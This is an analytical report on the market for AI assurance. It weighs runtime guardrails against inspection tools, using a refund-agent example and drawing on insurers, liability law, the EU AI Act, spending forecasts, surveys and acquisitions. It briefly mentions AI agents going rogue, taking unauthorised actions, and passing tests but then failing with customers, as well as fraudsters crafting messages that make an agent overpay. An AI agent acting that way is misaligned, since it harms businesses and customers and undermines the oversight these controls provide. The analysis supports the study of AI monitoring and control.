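By these standards, a simple refund cap should sell well. A tool gateway gives it a standard place to run, a fixed rule makes few mistakes, and the shop can find its losses by comparing refunds with orders. However, no equivalent of the card rule requires it. A guardrail that judges whole conversations should be harder to sell because it also produces more false positives.

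Security vendors could sell the same protection to everyone. A pattern that identified the Slammer worm worked for a bank or a bakery, so a vendor could write it once and send it to every customer. Networks did have local quirks, as Burbank's tree-tracking software shows, but the vendor could recognise a worm without understanding how the city managed its trees. AI guardrails for business decisions depend much more on local knowledge, because a $400 refund can be correct at one shop and a serious error at another. Improvements made for one customer therefore do less for the next.

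Many AI failures also have no attacker. Most of the refund agent's 100 monthly errors might come from misread policies or missing data. Tools that search for signs of an attack would miss these errors because nothing in the customer's message would look suspicious. But a refund request reaches the payment system as an amount and an order number in labelled fields. Checking those fields can be easier than recognising an attack in ordinary web traffic, where almost any text might be legitimate.

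AI agents and websites may differ most in what happens after an inspection. When a reviewer finds a flaw in a website's code, a programmer can usually fix it permanently, which is why the PCI Security Standards Council could argue in 2008 that a review might protect a site as well as a firewall. A test that catches an AI agent overpaying usually doesn't reveal a faulty line of code. The shop can change the agent's instructions or switch models, but the agent may still make the error in a differently worded conversation. Inspection is therefore a poorer substitute for control in AI than it was in web security, and a market that supplied too little control would do more harm.

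It is also early to judge that market by the standards of older ones. Intrusion prevention took about four years to grow from a few basic appliances into a business that could overtake intrusion detection. Eight years after that, only 11% of users surveyed by SANS were blocking automatically on all their traffic. AWS made its control for agents' tool calls widely available in March 2026. Even if business models had no effect, the security industry's experience suggests that most buyers of AI guardrails would still be using them cautiously at the end of 2026.

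## Insurers, liability and law as sources of demand

Unlike an auditor or a purchasing department, an insurer pays when something goes wrong, so it should want tools that prevent harm as well as tools that document it.

The refund shop's ordinary losses are a poor fit for insurance. Wrong refunds cost it about $432,000 every year, so an insurer would charge at least that much plus its own costs. Insurance makes more sense for rare, large losses. Suppose fraudsters have a 1% chance each year of finding a message that makes the agent pay out all weekend, at a cost of $5 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. An hourly limit on total refunds that cut such a loss by 80% would save the insurer an average of $40,000 a year. If the limit cost the shop $20,000 a year, the insurer could take $30,000 off the premium, and both would be $10,000 better off.

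The insurer would want a test report to help it set the premium, even though the report would not make the loss smaller. If the insurer mistook a shop with a 5% chance of this loss for one with a 1% chance, it would undercharge by $200,000 a year. Insurers therefore have reasons to want inspection when they choose clients and set premiums, and control once they have taken on the risk.

The discount works only if the insurer can tell whether the limit is on. Otherwise the insurer has to charge careful and careless shops the same premium, and a fully insured shop gains nothing by paying for a limit. This is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risk.

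### What cyber insurers came to require

Cyber insurers faced the same problem and eventually began to demand specific controls. They now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, according to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Multi-factor authentication is a form of runtime control because it requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and so can stop a thief who has only a password. Customers can often set endpoint detection to alert without blocking.

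Insurers first relied mainly on questionnaires. *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation* (Buckley, 2026) summarises a panel at which the mathematician Lukasz Szpruch called these questionnaires superficial and said companies often chose insurers that asked for less. An insurer that insisted on a control could lose the customer to one that didn't, much as a strict auditor can lose a client.

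The answers could also be wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a manufacturer's policy after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the manufacturer had claimed to use multi-factor login but had it only on its firewall, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Trout reports that many insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously.

There is good evidence that multi-factor login works. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), a study by Microsoft researchers, estimated that it cut the risk of a compromised account by about 99%. The evidence that insurers' requirements reduced losses is much weaker. Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable and that its loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, is under control. But an insurer that pays $70 million in claims on $100 million of premiums can halve that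 ratio by doubling its prices, without preventing any attacks. Many companies would also have adopted multi-factor login anyway. Insurers probably helped spread multi-factor login, but nobody has clearly measured how much harm that prevented.

Multi-factor login was also easy to require because it works in much the same way at every company and an insurer can ask about it in one line, whereas a refund limit has to suit each shop. Existing requirements may not help much with AI either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports an interview in which Erin Kenneally said that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has an interest in that figure, but the claim is plausible because a second login step does not stop an agent that is already logged in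 from misreading the returns policy.

### AI insurance in 2026

Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so a company might be covered for AI failures whose risk neither it nor its insurer had priced. Insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, more often by excluding it than by covering it, as the law firm Fenwick explains. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. By July insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)).

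That exclusion would barely affect the refund shop, because an overpaid refund is not bodily injury or property damage. Broader exclusions could matter more. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes an "absolute" AI exclusion from the insurer Berkley, but notes that cyber or property policies may still cover some business interruptions. Even a cyber policy may not clearly cover a loss that an agent causes by itself. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that companies are unsure whether such an agent fits the usual definition of an attacker.

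British insurers have been more willing to add explicit cover, while American ones have concentrated on exclusions (Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*). Companies get no discount for good controls under an exclusion, because it applies equally to a shop with a working refund limit and one without. But exclusions create customers for specialists. Trout lists four start-ups in this market: Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works.

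Armilla is a useful case because it changed how it earns money. It started in 2021 by selling software for evaluating AI, then launched AI liability insurance in April 2025. It told techUK's audience that it bases its decisions on detailed technical evaluations, declines some applicants, and refers them to partners for advice, governance software or legal help. If bearing losses led companies to build tools for controlling AI, Armilla might have started selling guardrails instead, so this counts somewhat against the business-model explanation. But Armilla changed its product as well as its source of income, so the case is far from a clean test.

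Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, fits the theory better. It plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad calls before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). A company that sold the refund shop both a guardrail and insurance would lose money whenever the guardrail missed an insured wrong refund. But unless the policy also covered wrongly refused refunds, the company would have a reason to block too many. The shop would need a contractual limit on false positives.

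### What AIUC-1 asks for

AIUC connects insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often require companies to take certain steps to get certified. In February 2026 AIUC issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents. The policy covers financial losses from the agent's false statements, as well as data leaks (TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026)).

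The July 2026 version of AIUC-1, which AIUC attached to its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, has 51 active requirements. About 20 call for restrictions on the agent or on access to it, and seven call for tests. Most of the others concern policies, plans, monitoring and records. AIUC-1 therefore calls for runtime control as well as inspection, much more clearly than most purchasing documents.

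AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as an example. Under its requirement on unsafe tool calls, a company should check each call before it runs, set transaction caps and keep a log. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary option. At least every three months, an outside tester must also try to make the agent misuse its tools.

The standard lets the company choose the size of the cap, so a $500 cap would comply but would not stop the shop's $400 refund. The requirement on tool calls also sets no limit on how many legitimate refunds the control may refuse. Letting users pause or stop the agent is optional, and some requirements that sound like control can be met with little. For protecting trade secrets, for instance, the only core measure is guidance on what people should not enter, and technical detection is supplementary.

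Certification also has some of the problems of other audits. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Its founders reply that a lax certificate would cost them money, because they insure the agents they certify.

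The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Traditional insurers back its ElevenLabs policy. If AIUC kept a tenth of the risk on a policy with expected losses of $50,000, it would expect to lose $5,000, much less than it would earn from a $20,000 certification fee. If it kept all the risk, it would have good reason to be strict about certification.

Partnership on AI concluded in its March 2026 report on demand for assurance that insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for increasing the use of assurance, because the two need many of the same things. Insurers need reliable assessments before they can reward safer companies, and assessors need customers before they can improve. Partnership on AI expects insurance to deal mainly with legal liability. It asks insurers to adjust premiums or cover according to how companies manage risk, including whether they use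 independent assurance (Wahl 2026, *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*). These proposals would also favour inspection at first, so a shop might earn a discount for an audit sooner than for a working refund limit.

### Working controls or proof of care

An insurer that covers legal liability saves money only when a control prevents a successful claim. The company that uses an AI system is often the easiest to sue. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Vendors usually limit their liability by contract, so the refund shop would probably bear most of a similar loss. But few customers would go to court over a refused $40 refund, so preventing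 such refusals would save the shop and its insurer little in claims.

Under current US law, people who sue over harm from AI generally have to prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024). Weil argues for strict liability, under which they wouldn't have to prove negligence.

Suppose an agent does $100,000 of harm a year and every victim sues. The company can spend $10,000 on tests and records that reduce the harm slightly, or $20,000 on a control that reduces it a lot. If a court would accept either as reasonable care, the company's total costs are as follows:

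| | Harm that remains | Company's cost under negligence | Company's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Tests and records | $90,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Working control | $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

The company chooses the records under negligence and the control under strict liability. However, a court might not accept the records as reasonable care. Under a well-known American test, omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. This control costs $20,000 and prevents $60,000 of harm, so leaving it out would be negligent. Courts can apply that test only if they know that a suitable control exists and how well it works, which is hard to establish for a new type of guardrail.

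Records can also count against a company. If the refund shop ran a guardrail in monitor mode and ignored its alerts, the log would show that the shop had known about the problem. To avoid this, the shop could turn on blocking, but it could also stop monitoring. Trout reports that cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This protects the insurer from claims but makes the next attack more likely.

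Some proposals would directly reward companies for being inspected. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes an approach that gives companies immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosures. A California bill, SB 813, proposed exempting developers from liability lawsuits if independent panels had approved their models. A developer could get this protection with good test results alone unless the panels also required working controls.

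California has also moved from liability towards disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, compare two of the state's bills. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for certain harms, and signed its replacement, SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that doesn't have to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it.

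The European Union has moved partly the other way. It withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, but its new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026. Victims will have to show that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless. This rewards safe products. It also rewards good records, because a court can presume a defect if a company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they would not help a customer who was simply refused a refund.

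### The EU AI Act's duties

The EU AI Act creates demand for assurance tools even before anyone sues. Its strictest duties for companies that sell or use AI apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

| Duty | What the law requires | Inspection or control |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | The provider shows before sale that the system meets the rules, usually by checking it itself | Inspection |
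| Logging | The system records events automatically, and users keep the logs for at least six months | Inspection |
| Human oversight | People can override the system's output or stop it safely | Makes control possible |
| Monitoring after sale | The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs | Inspection |
| Corrective action | The provider fixes, disables, withdraws or recalls a system that breaks the rules | Acts on the product, usually after the event |

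Human oversight comes closest to runtime control, but it can prevent harm only if someone can step in before a decision takes effect. A recruiter who can stop hiring software in the morning is too late to help any of the 10,000 applicants it rejected overnight. Requiring a recruiter to approve each rejection first would add a runtime control, though the recruiter may still approve nearly all of them without reading them.

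The Act requires a human check before action in one narrow case. When a system remotely identifies someone from their face or other physical traits, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. For most other high-risk systems, the provider must make it possible for a person to intervene, but the Act does not specify which outputs a person must approve.

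Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The duties are still a year or more away, so they explain little of what companies buy now. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. For the most capable models, these include testing, reporting serious incidents and reducing the risks that developers find.

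The panel that Buckley describes expects insurers to require at least compliance with the Act before covering high-risk systems. Since most of the Act's duties concern inspection, insurers that adopted them unchanged would mainly create more demand for inspection.

### Testing before release

American policy on the most capable models also centres on testing. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*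 (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). AI companies would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The last two measures are closer to a blocked software release than to a guardrail, because they would restrain developers but not check an agent's individual actions.

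Governments have good reasons to start with tests. A test before release gives officials a result while they can still delay the model, and they can repeat it if they doubt the developer's figures. A handful of companies make the most capable models, so a small team can test most of them. To check runtime controls the same way, officials would have to visit thousands of businesses, decide what each one's agent should be allowed to do, and return to see whether the control was still on.

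But testing a model reveals little about how a particular business uses it. AIUC argues that an assessment of the underlying model alone cannot show whether a configured agent is properly controlled. AIUC sells assessments of configured agents, but its argument has merit because a government test of the model would not reveal whether the shop's refund cap was too high.

Government tests can lead developers to add runtime controls when a model's release depends on the results. A developer whose model helps with cyberattacks may add a guardrail that blocks requests for such help if this lets it release the model sooner. The government would then have created demand for runtime controls without requiring a particular product, but only for controls against the dangers it chose to test for.

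## What the AI assurance market has built, bought and used

If sellers' incentives push the market towards inspection, the effect should be visible in what companies have built, bought and used. Four measures of this are the number of suppliers, customers' spending, the tools customers say they use, and the start-ups that larger companies have bought. They give different answers, mostly because each leaves out a different part of the market.

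### Counting suppliers

Of the 524 British suppliers in DSIT's survey, 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other things, 84 are specialists, and 33 are companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. The developers and specialists employ 96% of the sector's 12,572 workers. The other 215 firms employ only about 500 people, an average of fewer than three each. The specialists are 16% of the firms but produce over a third of the sector's economic output, about £360 million of £1.01 billion.

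A count of firms is therefore a poor measure of how much assurance work gets done. It is an even worse measure of what kind of work it is, because DSIT's definition largely excludes guardrails.

A 2023 government study counted 17 specialist AI assurance firms, and DSIT's later study counted 84. DSIT takes the increase as a sign of rapid growth, and some of it probably does reflect growth. But the earlier study covered the whole AI sector, and researchers who look specifically for assurance firms are likely to find more of them.

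Inventories of tools have a similar limitation. Ojewale and colleagues' *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* catalogues tools for auditing AI, so it can help show what auditors lack, but not how many guardrails are for sale.

*RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026*, by the research firm Forrester, reviews ten security start-ups in a competition at a large security conference. The winner, Geordie AI, finds the AI agents running in a company, maps the tools each one can reach, and records what they do. Forrester's own favourite, Realm Labs, monitors how a model is "thinking" while it runs. Both products work at runtime, but as described, they inspect AI systems rather than control them. This may only show where young security companies find it easiest to begin, since Wiz and CrowdStrike also started with inspection and added more active protection later.

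### What customers spend

Gartner (2026) estimates that customers will spend $2,835 million this year on "securing AI". It names four segments without defining them, so the last column below relies on their usual industry meanings.

| Segment | 2026 | 2027 | Inspection or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 million | $851 million | Both, from attack tests to runtime filters |
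| AI usage control | $433 million | $749 million | Mostly control, but some customers only monitor |
| AI governance platforms | $275 million | $462 million | Mostly inspection, with some runtime enforcement |
| AI gateways | $251 million | $429 million | Either, depending on the settings |
| Other | $1,368 million | $2,292 million | Unknown |

Application security protects AI systems that a company builds for itself, such as the refund agent. Usage control covers the outside AI services that employees use, and can stop them from pasting a customer list into a chatbot. Governance platforms keep an inventory of a company's AI systems and collect evidence for regulators.

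These figures are little help in estimating how spending is split between inspection and control. If all spending on gateways and usage control is for control, and all spending on governance is for inspection, then control accounts for between 24% and 90% of the total, depending on how much of application security and "other" is also control. Even that range is too narrow, because some customers use gateways only for logging, and some governance platforms can block.

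Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) illustrates the second problem. In it, analyst Lauren Kornutick says point-in-time audits are not enough and lists automated policy enforcement at runtime among the features customers should look for. The release also puts spending on governance platforms at $492 million in 2026, nearly 80% more than the figure Gartner gave six months later.

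Gartner does not explain the difference. It may have revised its estimate, or the August figure may cover only platforms that it counts as security products. The growth rates also differ widely. In the February forecast, spending passes $1 billion by 2030, which requires growth of about 19% a year, while in the August forecast it grows by 68% in 2027 alone. Since one firm's forecasts for a single segment differ this much, small differences between segments mean little.

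Gartner's growth forecasts don't show customers turning away from control. It expects usage control to grow fastest in 2027, at 73%, followed by gateways at 70.9%, which would raise their combined share of spending from 24.1% to 24.6%. Gartner analyst Shailendra Upadhyay expects adoption to speed up as runtime protection and gateways become more reliable and customers gain confidence in them. This fits the engineering explanation better than the business-model one, since it implies that customers are holding back because the products are unreliable.

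A count of security spending also leaves out much of the inspection that engineers buy. Engineers use LangSmith for debugging, so an engineering manager would be unlikely to report a subscription as security spending. Whiting (2026), in *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*, repeats a projection that AI observability will exceed $10 billion by 2030. Gartner forecasts $7.7 billion for all of securing AI in 2028. Dynatrace had reason to choose an optimistic projection, because it was announcing a large purchase in that market. Still, Gartner's security figures probably lean towards control for much the same reason that DSIT's assurance figures lean towards inspection.

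A forecast that seems to be about control has the same ambiguity. Gartner (2025) predicted that "guardian agents", AI systems that oversee other AI systems, would account for at least 10% to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. It describes three types: reviewers check what an AI system produces, monitors track its actions so that a person or another system can follow up, and protectors adjust or block actions during operations. Only protectors are clearly runtime controls, and Gartner does not estimate their share, so the prediction could come true even if hardly any of the guardian agents sold could block actions.

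### What customers say they use

Surveys of use can include free tools and tools that companies build themselves. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, which received 1,340 responses over two weeks in November and December 2025, gives the most detail on inspection. About 89% of respondents had some form of observability for their agents, and 62% could examine individual steps and tool calls. Fewer ran tests before release (52.4%) or used live scoring (37.3%). Among those with agents already in production, 94% had observability and 44.8% used live scoring.

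The more effort one of these tools takes, the less widely it is used. Recording needs a few lines of code. Testing needs somebody to write the test cases, and live scoring also needs a grader that the team trusts. Usage matches vendors' financial incentives less well. Live scoring is the least used of the three, even though several observability vendors earn more when customers score everything.

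The 89% is almost certainly too high for businesses in general. LangChain sells observability and ran the survey publicly, so it probably attracted many of its own users. Technology companies supplied 63% of the responses, and about half came from companies with fewer than 100 people. LangChain also published no figures on guardrails, so we can't tell from its survey whether companies use more inspection than control. The 20% who named response time as the main obstacle to putting agents into production would not welcome a guardrail that added several seconds, which hints at a limit on demand for control.

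*The agent security gap*, a June 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, covers both inspection and control. Of the 107 people surveyed, all at organisations with more than 100 employees, 49% enforced limited permissions on their agents at runtime, 47% observed what the agents did, and 30% isolated their riskiest agents in sandboxes. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of more than nine points, so the first two figures are effectively equal.

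So runtime control was about as common as inspection among these organisations. VentureBeat's *Agentic security* describes a later wave, in which about two-thirds of organisations enforced permissions but only a fifth isolated their most critical agents.

Permissions are a coarse form of control, however. The refund agent needs permission to call the refund tool to do its job. A system that checked only permissions would stop the agent from deleting customer records but let it pay $400 on a $40 order. Companies could therefore report a lot of runtime control and still have nothing that prevents wrong refunds.

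Stricter survey questions produce lower figures. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that only 34.2% of organisations check an agent's authorisation at the moment it tries to act. The others rely on permissions they granted earlier and may review periodically. The figure appears to come from the study of 202 IT and security leaders in TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*. Cequence, the security company that sponsored the 2019 firewall survey, also sponsored this study, and it benefits if companies feel exposed.

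### Budgets and priorities

VentureBeat also surveyed 108 people about AI security between January and March 2026. It reported that monitoring fell to 24% of security budgets in February, as some companies moved money into enforcement and sandboxes, and returned to 45% in March. This is weak evidence that companies moved back from enforcement to monitoring, because the survey had only 50 respondents in February and 20 in March. The percentages may instead count people who named monitoring as their main investment. If so, they represent 12 people in February and nine in March, and the difference could well be chance.

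The same survey's results on buyers' priorities were steadier. In each of the three months, 68% to 72% of respondents named preventing unauthorised actions as a priority, more than named any other. That counts against the idea that buyers simply prefer inspection. But naming a priority in a survey doesn't commit a buyer to anything, and a buyer who wants prevention may still refuse to tolerate false positives.

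In August 2026, VentureBeat asked 140 respondents which reliability investment they expected to grow most over the next year (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Thirty percent chose human review, and 58% chose one of three kinds of inspection: observability (26%), automated evaluation (21%), or safety and policy evaluation (11%). The published options did not include guardrails, so respondents who expected spending on guardrails to grow most could not say so.

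Human review is a runtime control when an agent has to wait for approval. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for changes to live systems rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. They had some reason to be cautious, since 61% of respondents whose organisations tested AI before release reported that an agent or feature had passed its tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers.

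The change between July and August may reflect the samples more than the market. VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups each month. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59%, which is hard to believe of the same companies in one month. Plumb points out that trust also fell among senior buyers alone, so a different mix of job roles does not explain all of the decline. The August figures are still a useful snapshot, and they indicate that many companies test their agents and then have a person approve the result anyway.

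### Gaps on both sides

Surveys suggest that many companies can't fully inspect what their agents do, which is not what we would expect if the market had favoured inspection over control. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human approval, but only 49% can audit everything the agents do. VentureBeat cites a survey of 919 people by Gravitee, a company that sells gateways, in which only 21% could see what their agents were doing at runtime. LangChain's 89% and Gravitee's 21% can hardly measure the same thing, since a company that logs one agent out of ten has "some form of observability" even if its security team can't see the other nine.

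Complaints about control are common too. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, in which over half said their AI could act on its own and 87% saw a gap in approval and control. Almost anyone who can think of an improvement will say yes to such a general question, so the answers show dissatisfaction but not which product is missing.

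The gap that best fits the business-model explanation is in control over spending. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21% of enterprises cannot halt an agent's runaway spending in real time. A spending limit is one of the easiest runtime controls to write, because the software only has to add up charges and compare the total with a cap. Technical difficulty is therefore a poor explanation for leaving it out, and many of the companies best placed to provide it earn more when agents run for longer. But some products, including LangSmith's gateway, already offer such limits, so some of the 21% may not have turned one on.

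### Which start-ups larger companies bought

Acquisitions show what established companies expect to sell. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight purchases of AI security start-ups over 18 months. The first eight rows below use Forrester's prices and purposes. The other three deals took place in 2026.

| Buyer | Start-up | Price | Purpose | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Launch an AI security product | Unclear |
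| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million | Validate AI models | Both |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Add AI governance to a network service | Unclear |
| Check Point | Lakera | About $300 million | Add runtime guardrails | Control |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | Detect and respond to attacks on AI | Both |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $250 million | Monitor the use of generative AI | Inspection, with doubts |
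| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Defend models while they run | Control |
| Tenable | Apex Security | About $105 million | Extend risk management to AI | Inspection |
| Dynatrace | Arize | $915 million | Trace and evaluate agents | Inspection |
| Cisco | Galileo | Not stated | Evaluate agents and block bad outputs | Both |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Not stated | Test agents during development | Inspection |

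Several of these classifications are debatable. Validating a model is inspection, but Cisco also built guardrails from Robust Intelligence's technology. SentinelOne wanted Prompt Security for monitoring, but a tool that reads employees' prompts before they leave the company could also block those prompts. Cato's service carries its customers' network traffic, so it could enforce rules about AI or report violations. CrowdStrike's "response" might mean stopping an attack or alerting the customer's staff.

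In Forrester's eight deals, buyers paid about $480 million for start-ups that mainly sold control and $355 million for those that mainly sold inspection. Adding Arize raises the inspection total to $1,270 million, so which total is larger depends on a single purchase. About half of the money in the nine deals with known prices went to start-ups that were mixed or hard to classify.

Acquisition prices also reflect more than demand for a product. Forrester says buyers wanted skilled staff, quick entry to the market, and customers among the largest companies, and above all did not want to be the only big vendor with nothing to offer for AI security. Daws (2026) reports in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability* that Dynatrace completed the purchase by early October, and that about $100 million of Arize's price consists of share awards for the employees joining Dynatrace.

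The buyers' existing products explain the purchases better than a general preference for inspection or control. Check Point and F5 already sold products that sit in the path of network traffic, and they bought start-ups whose tools block. Dynatrace sold monitoring and bought a company that traces agents. Tenable sold software for finding weaknesses and bought similar software for AI. This is a kind of business-model effect, but it pushes sellers in different directions.

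### When a guardrail becomes part of a suite

A security company can profit from a guardrail without charging extra for it if the guardrail keeps enough customers from leaving. The independent guardrail in the earlier example brought in $10,000 a month from each customer and cost $6,000 a month per customer to serve and support. Suppose a security company with 100 customers buys the guardrail's maker and includes the product in its suite at no extra charge. If 20 customers use it, the company spends $120,000 a month on serving and supporting them. If the company makes $15,000 a month from each suite customer, it breaks even when the guardrail keeps eight customers from leaving.

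A company can therefore afford to supply controls that would never pay for themselves as a separate product. The buyer also avoids most of the approvals that make guardrails slow to sell, because it already has a contract with the supplier and has probably installed the suite. Bundling weakens the argument that unprofitable controls don't get built. It also makes it harder for independent guardrail companies to compete, because they have to persuade customers to pay $10,000 a month for something a larger rival includes for free.

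Customers seem to choose tools that come with products they already have. In VentureBeat's June survey, 82% named a tool from a model developer or cloud provider as their main layer of agent security. OpenAI's guardrails were the most widely used, at 51%, while each specialist product was in the low single digits. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* found the same preference for built-in tools across its five surveys that month. Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead in gateways and governance platforms by adding AI features to existing products. Application security and usage control have more start-ups, which Gartner expects larger security companies to buy.

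A supplier has less reason to improve a control that nobody pays for separately. It earns the same whether the guardrail blocks wrong refunds, blocks legitimate ones or sits in monitor mode, as long as the customer renews. VentureBeat's respondents rated their security tools 4.2 out of 5 on average, even though 54% of organisations had had an agent security incident or a near miss. VentureBeat attributes the high ratings to convenience. The tools may also have prevented something worse, since two-thirds of those events were near misses that somebody caught in time. But 59% planned to add or replace tools within a year, so their satisfaction was limited.

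A suite can also be described as offering "control" while blocking little. In March 2026 Microsoft announced Agent 365, for managing and securing AI agents, together with a new version of its Microsoft 365 package, and VentureBeat gave the price of the solution as $99 a month. VentureBeat's comparison of cloud providers the following month found that Agent 365 could monitor tool calls but could not block one in progress, and that Google's Model Armor did not inspect the contents of tool calls, so it would not have detected the amount of a refund. The comparison leaves out the control for tool calls that AWS had released in March, and providers may since have filled the gaps it found.

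### When a model developer owns the test

OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes software that attacks and tests AI applications. OpenAI (2026) says that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo's tools. It plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and to continue developing the open-source version.

The change of owner may not matter much for debugging. If the refund shop runs its agent on an OpenAI model, both OpenAI and the shop benefit from finding faults before customers do. OpenAI can also make testing a standard part of building an agent, which would reach developers who would never have installed a separate tool.

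The conflict of interest appears when the shop uses the tool to choose between OpenAI and a competitor. Suppose 12 of 200 attacks succeed against OpenAI's model and 10 succeed against the competitor's. OpenAI, which owns the tool, then adds 20 attacks of a new kind, of which one succeeds against its own model and five against the competitor's. OpenAI's model now has 13 failures and the competitor's has 15, so the ranking has reversed. The owner could cause this just by choosing which kind of attack to work on first, even if every test were realistic and every result correct.

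There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this. The open-source version also makes it easier to catch, because anyone can read the tests and add others. That protection would weaken if the best tests appeared only in the paid platform. The shop can protect itself more directly by writing tests from its own past refunds, which neither model developer has seen.

Dynatrace, which owns Arize, and Check Point, which owns Lakera, have less of a conflict because neither competes with the main model developers. An assurance company can therefore lose its corporate independence without losing its independence from the systems it tests. Of the eleven purchases, OpenAI's is the clearest case of a company losing independence from the systems it tests.

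### Who should run the checks

Some people argue that, because of such conflicts, a separate company should supply the layer that oversees AI agents. The practical case for this is strong. Plumb reports that the median enterprise runs three platforms for coordinating agents, partly because companies distrust any single vendor's security and want to impose their own controls. According to VentureBeat, a provider's controls apply only within that provider's systems. If the refund shop used one company's model and kept another's as a backup, it would have to set its refund cap in both systems and update both whenever the cap changed. An independent gateway could apply one cap to both agents.

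A guardrail from a separate supplier may also make different mistakes from the agent it checks. Suppose a guardrail misses 10 of an agent's 100 wrong refunds each month. If it used the same model as the agent, it might misread an ambiguous returns policy in the same way and could miss 50 or more. Another company's guardrail could still share some of the agent's mistakes, because models from different developers can have the same weaknesses. A fixed rule that compares the refund with the order would not depend on a model.

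One argument against independent checks is that the company running the model can often check it better and more cheaply. Anthropic's classifier design that is cheapest to run reuses calculations from inside the main model, which an outside vendor normally cannot see. A separate guardrail also adds another network delay, another company that holds customers' messages, and another service that can fail. VentureBeat's figures also suggest that few organisations have bought independent layers, and a slightly compromised control that is switched on will usually prevent more harm than an independent one that is never installed.

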